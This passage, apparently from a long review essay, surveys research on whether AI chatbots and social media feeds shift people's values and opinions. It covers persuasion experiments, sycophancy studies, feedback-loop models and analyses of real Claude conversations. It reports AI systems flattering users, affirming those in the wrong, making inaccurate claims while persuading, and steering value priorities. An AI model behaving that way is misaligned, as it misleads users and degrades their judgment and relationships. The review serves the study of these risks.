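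Participants worked through the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 of them spent up to ten minutes talking with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to act as a thinking partner without naming any values or making recommendations. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers then calculated a "personal focus" score, which compares the weight a person gives to independence, pleasure and success with the weight they give to tradition, security and the welfare of others.

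All three chatbots moved people toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the written summary did (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the change came from a higher rating for ambition and power, while concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. How much people liked a chatbot did not predict how far they moved. By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference from the control group was close to zero.

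The cause is not entirely clear, because the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time spent thinking about someone else's career might alone lead people to give ambition more weight. Still, the shift was in the same direction for all three products, even though they came from competing companies and none had been instructed to influence people's values.

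Rahman and colleagues interpret the shift as a change in which values were active while people were making a judgment. It disappeared within minutes, so it was not a change in lasting principles. It could still matter, because people often consult a chatbot when they are deciding something. Someone who takes a job in another city after such a conversation will have to live with the move long after their priorities have changed back.

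Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 attempts to change people's value priorities without AI, which found small to medium effects, about the same size as their own. In one experiment, a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Researchers in the non-AI experiments generally chose a value in advance and targeted it openly, for example by asking participants to analyse the reasons for holding it. The chatbots were unusual in producing a similar immediate effect while trying to stay neutral, but the effect did not last. An obvious next experiment is to have a chatbot deliver one of the successful exercises, then measure the effect months later. If a 30-minute exercise can shift people's values for four weeks, a chatbot may not need to be exceptionally persuasive to do the same to many people.

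### What political persuasion adds

The largest experiments concern political opinions rather than values. Opinions, like verdicts, can change while the values behind them stay the same. But these experiments give much better measurements of how much AI can change people's minds and how long the change lasts.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale toward the position the model defended. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points overall, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. One month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36%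 to 42% of the original effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. This suggests that the models mostly changed people's beliefs about the policies and had little effect on their values, although the study did not measure values.

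Models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making so many claims. People who change their opinions because of these errors have been misinformed, and evidence can in principle correct that.

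Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. When researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were very poor at telling which claims were false, and true and false claims were about equally persuasive.

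The same team contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. If people lost 60% of the remaining shift every month, as the one-month results from 2025 suggest, almost nothing would be left after ten months. A small part of a changed opinion may therefore last much longer than the rest.

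Behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether a conversation has changed someone's values. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in experiments with 14,779 people that AI conversations raised the rate of signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on what people did were not correlated with the effects on what they thought. Dai's attacker, who measures success by counting actions that benefit the attacker, could therefore collect many signatures without changing anyone's convictions.

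Election experiments test opinions that people may hold more firmly. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which over 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of this remained a month later. The shift was more than 10 points on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. If firmly held views are harder to change, values may be even harder to change. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that candidate ratings shifted by about ten points when the researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland, so the pattern isn't perfect.

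### From one conversation to years of them

Nearly all these experiments test one session with paid volunteers. They can establish that a conversation caused a change and how large it was at first. The closing-window argument is about influence that continues for years, and repetition could make a small effect larger. If a conversation moves a person 10 points and 40% of any accumulated shift survives each month, 4 points would remain a month after a single conversation. With one conversation a month, the shift remaining just before each new conversation would grow but level off at about 6.7 points, or 10 × 0.4/(1 − 0.4). This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. They might work better if the person comes to trust the chatbot, or worse if the person gets bored.

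The most direct evidence on repeated persuasion comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Eight weeks is short compared with a childhood spent with AI tutors, and the experiment again measured political opinion. Still, the result is evidence against small effects adding up quickly.

In ordinary life, people can also ignore a chatbot, and they hear opposing arguments from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a less open attempt might work differently. Suspicion can protect people too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Hearing from several sources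 can help, but it gives less protection when they lean the same way. All three chatbots in the study by Rahman and colleagues pushed people toward personal focus, so checking one chatbot's advice against another's would have meant a second push in the same direction.

The experiments also do not set a limit on what stronger models could do. The 2025 study of 707 issues estimated that ten times more computing power in training would add only about 1.6 points of persuasion, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Better training methods could therefore matter more than size. A future system might also use a method that none of these experiments tried, such as trying to persuade one person over many years.

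There is strong evidence that AI can influence people at scale, but only weak evidence that it can change their values. One model can hold millions of conversations at once, and even an average shift of two points could decide a close election. Large-scale influence on opinions and verdicts is therefore already feasible wherever people are willing to talk to the model. The evidence on values comes mainly from two experiments by Lyu and colleagues, which suggest that a chatbot can alter a general moral outlook for at least two weeks.

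The case for committing early also depends on values being corrupted quickly. After the conversations ended, the shift in value priorities disappeared by the next task, and most of the change in political opinions faded within months. The changes in moral judgment faded less, but Teng, Lyu and their colleagues tracked them for only about two weeks.

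## Experiments and models of AI that agrees with its users

In most of the persuasion experiments, the chatbots had instructions to defend a position. Ordinary chatbots usually have no such instructions, and a more common fault is sycophancy. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its users already think should strengthen their values rather than change them. If that is the main effect of AI, people who fear they are running out of time to commit to their values before AI changes them may be worrying about the wrong danger.

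Models agree too readily partly because of how they are trained. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same message, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. Suppose a user complains that her sister is selfish. One answer sympathises and adds reasons to think so, while the other asks how the sister might see things. Even if people pick the sympathetic answer only slightly more often, training can turn that preference into a general habit. Training on approval can also reward manipulation, but confirming someone's opinion is usually an easier way to please them than changing it.

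In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), written before ChatGPT existed, AI safety researcher Beth Barnes expected that companies training their systems on naive customer feedback would end up with AI that tells people what they want to hear and locks in their misconceptions. She thought this would happen even if nobody set out to make the AI persuasive.

Later experiments support the first half of that warning. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one version of a GPT model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, it still finished with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the same model without those instructions. But when 200 people discussed public policies with the different versions, they rated the accurate one 0.78 points lower for respect on a five-point scale, and also lower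 for satisfaction and trust. They may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement, but training on their ratings would discourage both.

Sycophancy also has causes other than approval. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models to display one of 15 traits, from empathy and honesty to deception. Every trait made the models more validating and sycophantic.

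### Quarrels, opinions and choices

The most worrying results concern quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models still affirmed what the writers had done in 51% of cases on average.

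Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those whose AI took their side felt more in the right, by 1.04 to 2.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 to 1.45 points. The real quarrels produced the smallest effects. Telling participants that the reply came from a human did not change how much it swayed them.

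People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. The "dependence" in the title refers to this intention, which people stated after a single session and which is weak evidence that anyone became dependent.

These experiments compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one and included no neutral chatbot. The agreeable chatbot may have hardened people's views, the critical one may have softened them, or both may have happened. Only the first effect would count as entrenchment. Cheng and colleagues found a neutral reply difficult to write because readers often took it as implicit approval.

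Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants first stated, for example, how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made their attitudes more extreme, made them more certain, and made them more likely to consider themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. The shifts came from chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

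Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the best test so far of ordinary chatbots, because it includes decisions that people made without any AI. Each of 1,510 Americans faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. After saying which way they were leaning, they decided alone, talked for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

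The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, reducing the gap between their decisions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot, which favoured the user's leaning in 77% of its considerations, cancelled most of the convergence but did not widen the gap.

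Information probably explains much of this. A chatbot that takes the user's side 62% of the time still gives a good deal of information on the other side, and on questions with a correct answer the conversations made people more accurate. Users may also discount a chatbot's agreement because they expect it to flatter them. Frequent AI users converged more than others, which fits that explanation. Companies also do not seem to be making the problem steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026. All favoured the user's side, but less than the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment did, and there was no upward trend after 2024.

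The 30 decisions touch few people's sense of who they are. Dividing three dollars, for example, gives a person less to defend than deciding whether a brother deserves an apology. Decisions with a moral side showed as much convergence as the rest, but Conlon and Schwardmann accept that results could differ on subjects closer to a person's identity. Hardening has so far appeared mainly on such subjects, and it is unclear how much of it ordinary chatbots cause in people who would otherwise have consulted nobody.

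In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated conversations with an AI make people steadily more certain. They had people discuss personal problems with an AI every other day for three weeks. The study had 1,364 participants, including a group that used no AI. Users of the sycophantic AI became no more certain of their views, and no less humble about what they knew, than users of a neutral one.

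Their relationships changed slightly instead. They spent as much time with others as before, but they became nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family, and they were a little less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). These changes could still matter for values, because friends and relatives often tell people when they are wrong. If people bring them fewer problems, sycophantic AI could leave a mistaken value unchallenged without making anyone hold it more firmly.

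### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that a chatbot that agrees with its users can mislead even a perfectly rational person. The person has some initial evidence and several possible explanations, picks one as a guess and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and supply examples typical of the world as it is, so the person would eventually favour the explanation closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supplies examples typical of a world in which the guess is true. The person updates on these examples correctly, using Bayes' rule, and their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot chose a fair sample.

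The woman with the difficult sister gives a small numerical example. Suppose 80% of the stories about the sister show selfishness if she is selfish, and 40% do if she is not. The sister is not selfish, but the woman starts out thinking both possibilities equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. Each selfish story doubles the odds that the sister is selfish, because such a story is twice as likely if she is (0.8/0.4). Each generous story divides the odds by three (0.2/0.6).

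Ten typical stories would include four selfish and six generous ones. The odds would become 2⁴/3⁶, or 16 to 729, and the woman would put the chance that her sister is selfish at about 2%. But if she offers "selfish" as her guess, and the chatbot helps her recall ten stories that match it, eight selfish and two generous, the odds become 2⁸/3², or about 28 to 1. She is then 97% sure that her sister is selfish, which is false, even though every story she heard may be true.

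If she had guessed "not selfish", matching stories would have taken her to 2%, which is the right answer, but only by luck. Among many women in her position, half would guess each way, so half would end up near 97% and half near 2%. Their average would stay close to the 50% where they all began. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, belief averaged over all the guesses and examples is the same after the conversation as before it, so the group as a whole learns nothing.

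This works only if people do not know how the chatbot chooses its examples. A woman who knew that it would pick stories to match any guess would learn nothing from them and stay at 50%. Conlon and Schwardmann may have found no widening gap partly because people have some of this knowledge and partly because real chatbots select examples less strictly.

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind it and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Participants then saw two more sequences from a chatbot and revised their guesses. The rule was three even numbers, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two.

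| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chatbot without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the unmodified chatbot did about as badly as those using the one that deliberately confirmed guesses. The difference between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14), so the contrast between the unmodified chatbot and random numbers is the more reliable result. Even with random numbers, about seven in ten people failed to find the rule, but the sharp drop in their confidence suggests that most noticed something was wrong.

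Few people care about a rule for even numbers, and values may have no hidden rule behind them, but people often use particular cases as evidence about what matters. Someone who suspects that loyalty matters more than honesty and asks a chatbot for examples may hear only about times when honesty did harm. Even if there is no moral truth, this person may be wrong about what they would conclude after hearing counterexamples.

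### Models that learn from the people they influence

The same double counting could in principle harden the beliefs of a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to users, and then learn again from what those users write. Users mistake the AI's opinion for an independent one, although it partly consists of their own. Qiu and colleagues call the result lock-in, meaning a confident false belief that evidence can hardly shift. This is closer to entrenchment than to a set of values that holds power.

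Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown quantity. The people take new measurements at every step and also hear the AI's estimate. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 accepts the other's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 cuts it to a tenth. The group is certain to miss the truth if

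(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

and certain to reach it otherwise. The left side measures how much an opinion grows on its way from the people to the AI and back. Above 1, the echo grows faster than new measurements arrive, so early errors become permanent. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

That seems alarmingly easy, but it depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the group would miss the truth only if λ₂ were above 1, meaning that people trusted the AI's estimate more than their own. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows.

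They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether a falling population is good for the young. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale, and some copies changed sides.

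Simulated people are poor evidence about real ones. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 simulated people the values of real respondents to the World Values Survey and let them debate subjects such as retirement age. In their first two conversations, fewer than half clearly expressed their assigned values. The share with moderate values also shrank, from 20% at the start to between 7% and 13% at the end, depending on the model. Another language model did the scoring, so these figures are approximate. But they suggest that a simulated society can lose its moderates because of biases in the model that generates everyone's responses.

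After those first conversations, only 2% to 6% of the simulated people changed their values, whereas whole populations shifted in the simulations by Qiu and colleagues. This may be because Qiu and colleagues told their copies how much to trust the authority. Their simulations show how a loop could produce agreement, but provide little evidence about whether people would behave the same way.

Qiu and colleagues therefore analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models on a third-party website. They sorted the ideas in users' own messages into a tree, with related ideas on neighbouring branches, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen ideas usually were. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three switches to a new GPT version for which they had enough data. Over the whole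 period, however, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

The downturns could have other causes. Users may have moved some kinds of work between models, and GPT-4 was missing from the data for four months. Qiu and colleagues argue that most outside influences act gradually and would not change a trend on the day of a switch. But a new version that was better at certain tasks could, by drawing users toward those tasks. When they followed the heaviest users individually, they found that diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They say they do not know why the drops occurred.

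The measure also tracks what people write about, not which side they take. A month of argument about one election would lower diversity as much as a month of agreement. The chat data are therefore a reason to run experiments on the loop, but only weak evidence that values are becoming harder to change.

### When values harden and drift at once

If AI mainly entrenches people's existing values, the risk that it will corrupt those values before people can improve them (*c* in the earlier formula) is lower, which favours waiting. But people whose values have hardened also gain less from further thought. In the earlier example, waiting was better as long as the risk of corruption stayed below 20%. If hardening halved the gain from another decade of thought, so that values improved to 0.675 instead of 0.75, the limit would fall to about 11%.

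Commitment would not bring back the lost improvement, and it would make values that are already becoming fixed even harder to change. People who have stopped listening may start again after a bereavement, an unexpected friendship or a conversation with a better chatbot, but a strong commitment would stop their new views from having any effect. Sycophancy also distorts people's judgment about whether to commit. Those who mostly hear agreement are likely to overrate their present values, much as participants in the number puzzle grew more confident in guesses that were still wrong.

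Entrenchment and drift can happen together, because groups can move apart as each becomes more certain of its views. The women in the numerical example all began undecided and ended in two convinced camps, though the chatbot had only agreed with them. Something similar could happen in politics. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirror a user's political views more when they can infer those views from the conversation. Barnes imagined a late stage of this, in which parents fear manipulation by other people's AI and let their children hear only ideas that match their own, until society breaks up into isolated "ideological clades". Each group's values would stay fixed, but the values of society as a whole would drift because fewer people would be left in the middle.

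The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found is evidence against this happening with ordinary chatbots. It is more likely if people can choose how agreeable their chatbot is. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, 55% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, so the demand for agreement seems to have a limit.

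Both can also happen within one person. A chatbot may agree with everything a person says and still affect which of their values they talk about. For example, the neutral chatbots studied by Rahman and colleagues briefly led people to give ambition more weight. A man who enjoys being encouraged about his career may discuss it more often and grow more ambitious, while his concern for his neighbours slowly fades because it never comes up.

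If groups' values are diverging and becoming more rigid, a society may have no single set of present values to commit to, and the first group with enough power could lock in its own. But groups can agree on shared rules more easily while their values still overlap, which is a reason to settle some of those rules early.

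## What deployed chatbots and social media feeds show

In experiments, researchers choose the subject of a conversation and end it after a few minutes. In ordinary use, people ask chatbots about their own marriages and jobs, come back as often as they like, and act on the answers. If AI were already changing people's values on a large scale, records of this use might show it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer. To protect privacy, the team used software to analyze the conversations instead of reading them. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests for code, and a larger one rated the remaining 110,000 or so for three kinds of distortion.

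They illustrate the three kinds of distortion with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, the AI leads this person to believe the forest is only degraded scrubland. In value judgment distortion, the person knows the forest matters for wildlife, but the conversation pushes them, without their noticing, to think economic needs should come first. In action distortion, they still want to protect the forest but let the AI write their public comment, which fails to express their position.

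On this account, a value judgment is inauthentic if it does not fit the person's own values. Philosophers dispute whether authenticity is the right standard. It is also hard to apply here, because people seldom state their values when they ask for advice. Sharma and colleagues therefore rated how far users handed their moral judgments over to the AI, which is easier to observe.

They call this distortion "potential" and compare it to a patient's reliance on a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness, and so could harm the patient. Whether any harm follows depends on how the doctor uses that position.

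### Moral verdicts on request

Each kind of severe rating appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The table combines rates from the paper with those in a summary by Anthropic. The last column covers conversations with signs that the distortion had happened.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
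| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

For value judgments, about one conversation in 190 had moderate or severe potential. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

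Under the rating rules, a user who repeatedly asks whether they behaved selfishly in a family row over a wedding would count as moderate, and one who asks more than forty times whether they are a good person would count as severe. A conversation can get a mild rating even when Claude answers well, if the user keeps pressing for a verdict. Some long talks with a trusted relative would probably count as severe too. Sharma and colleagues have no such ratings for conversations between people, so the rates can't show whether Claude makes anyone more dependent on other people's moral judgment than they already were.

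The rules also leave out much of what worries researchers who study sycophancy. A conversation does not count as value judgment distortion if Claude only agrees with a moral judgment the user has already made, so a chatbot could harden many people's values without affecting that row of the table.

Sharma and colleagues checked the larger model against human labels on 50 conversations. Its rating matched the human one exactly 74% of the time and was within one step 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare conversations about relationships with those about software, but less reassuring for the rarest ratings. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors alone could account for the whole figure for value judgments.

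### Approval and regret

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same severity ratings to more than 560,000 conversations with such feedback, from October 2024 to November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received more approval than average. The pattern held across subjects, so users' preference for some subjects over others does not fully explain it.

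A company that trained its chatbot directly on this approval might therefore encourage people to hand over their judgment. Sharma and colleagues tested one safeguard, a preference model, which developers use to score possible answers during training. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to lead a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment, sampled 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best one. The share of disempowering answers changed little as a result. However, some answers counted as disempowering were mild, such as one telling an exhausted user, who had asked the chatbot to decide, to stop work and eat something.

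In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or people they were courting messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and later regretted it. They said things like "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Several lost relationships or were left in distress.

These cases count as distorted actions. The users' regret suggests that their values had not changed, because they could still see that the message was wrong by their own standards. Someone whose values had shifted to match the message would have had nothing to regret, so regret is a useful sign that people have acted against their values but a poor sign that their values have changed.

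The false beliefs in the study show how a lasting change might escape notice. Most users who had come to believe in conspiracies against them, or in similar fantasies, went on believing, and such conversations received above-average approval. A person with newly corrupted values might be just as satisfied. Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgments in the December sample, but they warn that their method depends on users recognising the harm within the same conversation. In the feedback data, conversations flagged for actual value distortion received low approval, but the researchers never found a confirmed example to check the flag against, so it is hard to know what it detected.

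### One transcript, several histories

Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner's jokes about her are acceptable. Claude says she deserves better, and she decides to leave. The same transcript could fit three different cases. She may always have put respect first and needed to hear someone say so. She may have put loyalty first until that evening, and dropped it because Claude's answer was so confident. Or she may agree tonight and return to her old priorities next week, much as the participants in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues did within minutes.

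To tell them apart, a researcher would need a record of the user's values at the start and again months later. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

Following the whole population over time does not solve this problem. The share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued for months rather than happening all at once, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining with each generation of its models.

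The people giving feedback may have changed instead. Overall approval rose from 76% to 84% over the period, which fits Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that fewer users were reporting basic failures. Personal conversations would then make up more of the feedback even if the conversations themselves stayed the same. This cannot fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, but users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The chat data on diversity of ideas have the same weakness.

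### Reordering a feed

Social media feeds are the closest most people come to living in an engineered environment. An algorithm chooses which posts each user sees and in what order, usually to keep them on the platform. Researchers can change some users' feeds and leave others unchanged, which provides the control group that records of chatbot use lack.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, ran an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which looked for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence. A political post counted as polarizing if it contained at least four kinds.

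After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed polarizing posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added a few more. The day after that week, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer polarizing posts were 2.11 degrees warmer, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder.

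Piccardi and colleagues point out that American feelings toward the other party took about three years to change by that much. The comparison may exaggerate the effect. The historical change lasted, but the study ended with that survey, so nobody knows whether its effect lasted too. The feeds had also changed people's anger and sadness while they were scrolling, but neither showed a detectable difference by the time of the survey. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer polarizing posts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

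When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Reordering the feed also did not measurably change how long people spent on the site. A platform could shift its users' feelings in this way without much complaint from them.

A longer test suggests that such effects are not confined to one tense week. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a six-month trial, run on three platforms at once, in which 9,386 people either kept their usual feeds or received one of five alternative algorithms. The alternatives reduced hostility between parties. However, this trial also took place around the 2024 election, and hostility toward a party is a feeling rather than a value.

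### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question of reversal more directly. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a feed selected by its algorithm and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stick to it. Before the experiment, roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one.

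People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combined all the questions about policies and political news, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. People who switched the algorithm off did not move back.

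| View held after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The experiment does not establish that the algorithm changes people permanently, because no participant switched it both on and off. The people who turned it off had already been using it for unknown lengths of time, and may have differed from those who turned it on in ways the researchers could not measure. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they accept that something like a desire for control could affect both which feed people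 choose and how they react to it.

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and some users then began to follow the activists. Among those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Someone who follows such an account will keep seeing its posts in a chronological feed, so turning off the algorithm removes only part of its influence.

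If this is right, the lasting effect is at least partly in the accounts a user follows rather than in the user's mind. This is easier to undo, since anyone can unfollow an account, though people who have come to like it may not want to. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's political polarization fell after they deactivated Facebook in 2018. Some effects of a platform can apparently fade once people stop using it, even if changing one setting does little.

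The table also hints that the algorithm did not keep pushing people further right every month. If it had, those who were already using it should have been well to the right of those who had used it for only seven weeks, but the two groups gave similar answers. The newcomers may have moved most of the way within weeks and then levelled off, as in the earlier arithmetic of repeated persuasion. The comparison is loose because the groups had chosen different feeds to begin with and X had changed owners less than a year before.

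### Slow change

None of these data show a large, irreversible change in values. The feed experiments measured opinions and feelings, and the effects were small. Neither switch on X detectably changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that these deeper identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of a few weeks allows.

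Seven weeks is too short to rule out a slow effect. The algorithm's estimated effect on partisan identity and hostility was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations either way. If a real shift of 0.03 occurred every seven weeks and never faded, it would exceed two standard deviations in ten years, which would be an enormous change. The similar answers of long-time and new users on current issues are evidence against this kind of steady accumulation, but they are weak evidence about values that nobody measured.

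Real-world evidence makes it easier to judge how many people a rare effect could reach. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the rate they found for Claude, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential for value judgment distortion. A laboratory experiment with a few hundred people would probably miss an effect that rare, and researchers could not ethically have participants end a marriage on a chatbot's advice. But the records of chatbot conversations with real stakes have no control group, and the social media feed experiments that do have one lasted six months at most.

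Most participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues were unaware that anything had changed, and most of the users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's help seemed content with them. These may be the most relevant findings for the closing-window argument, because they lend some support to the premise that people would not notice a corruption of their values or want to reverse it. They do not show that such corruption is happening, and people also fail to notice many harmless influences.

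Researchers could gather better evidence with existing technology. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their personal values before the experiment but did not ask again in the final survey. Asking the same questions at the end, and again a year or two later, would begin to show whether a feed can change what people value as well as how they feel about their opponents.

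## What makes influence manipulative, and whether that needs moral realism

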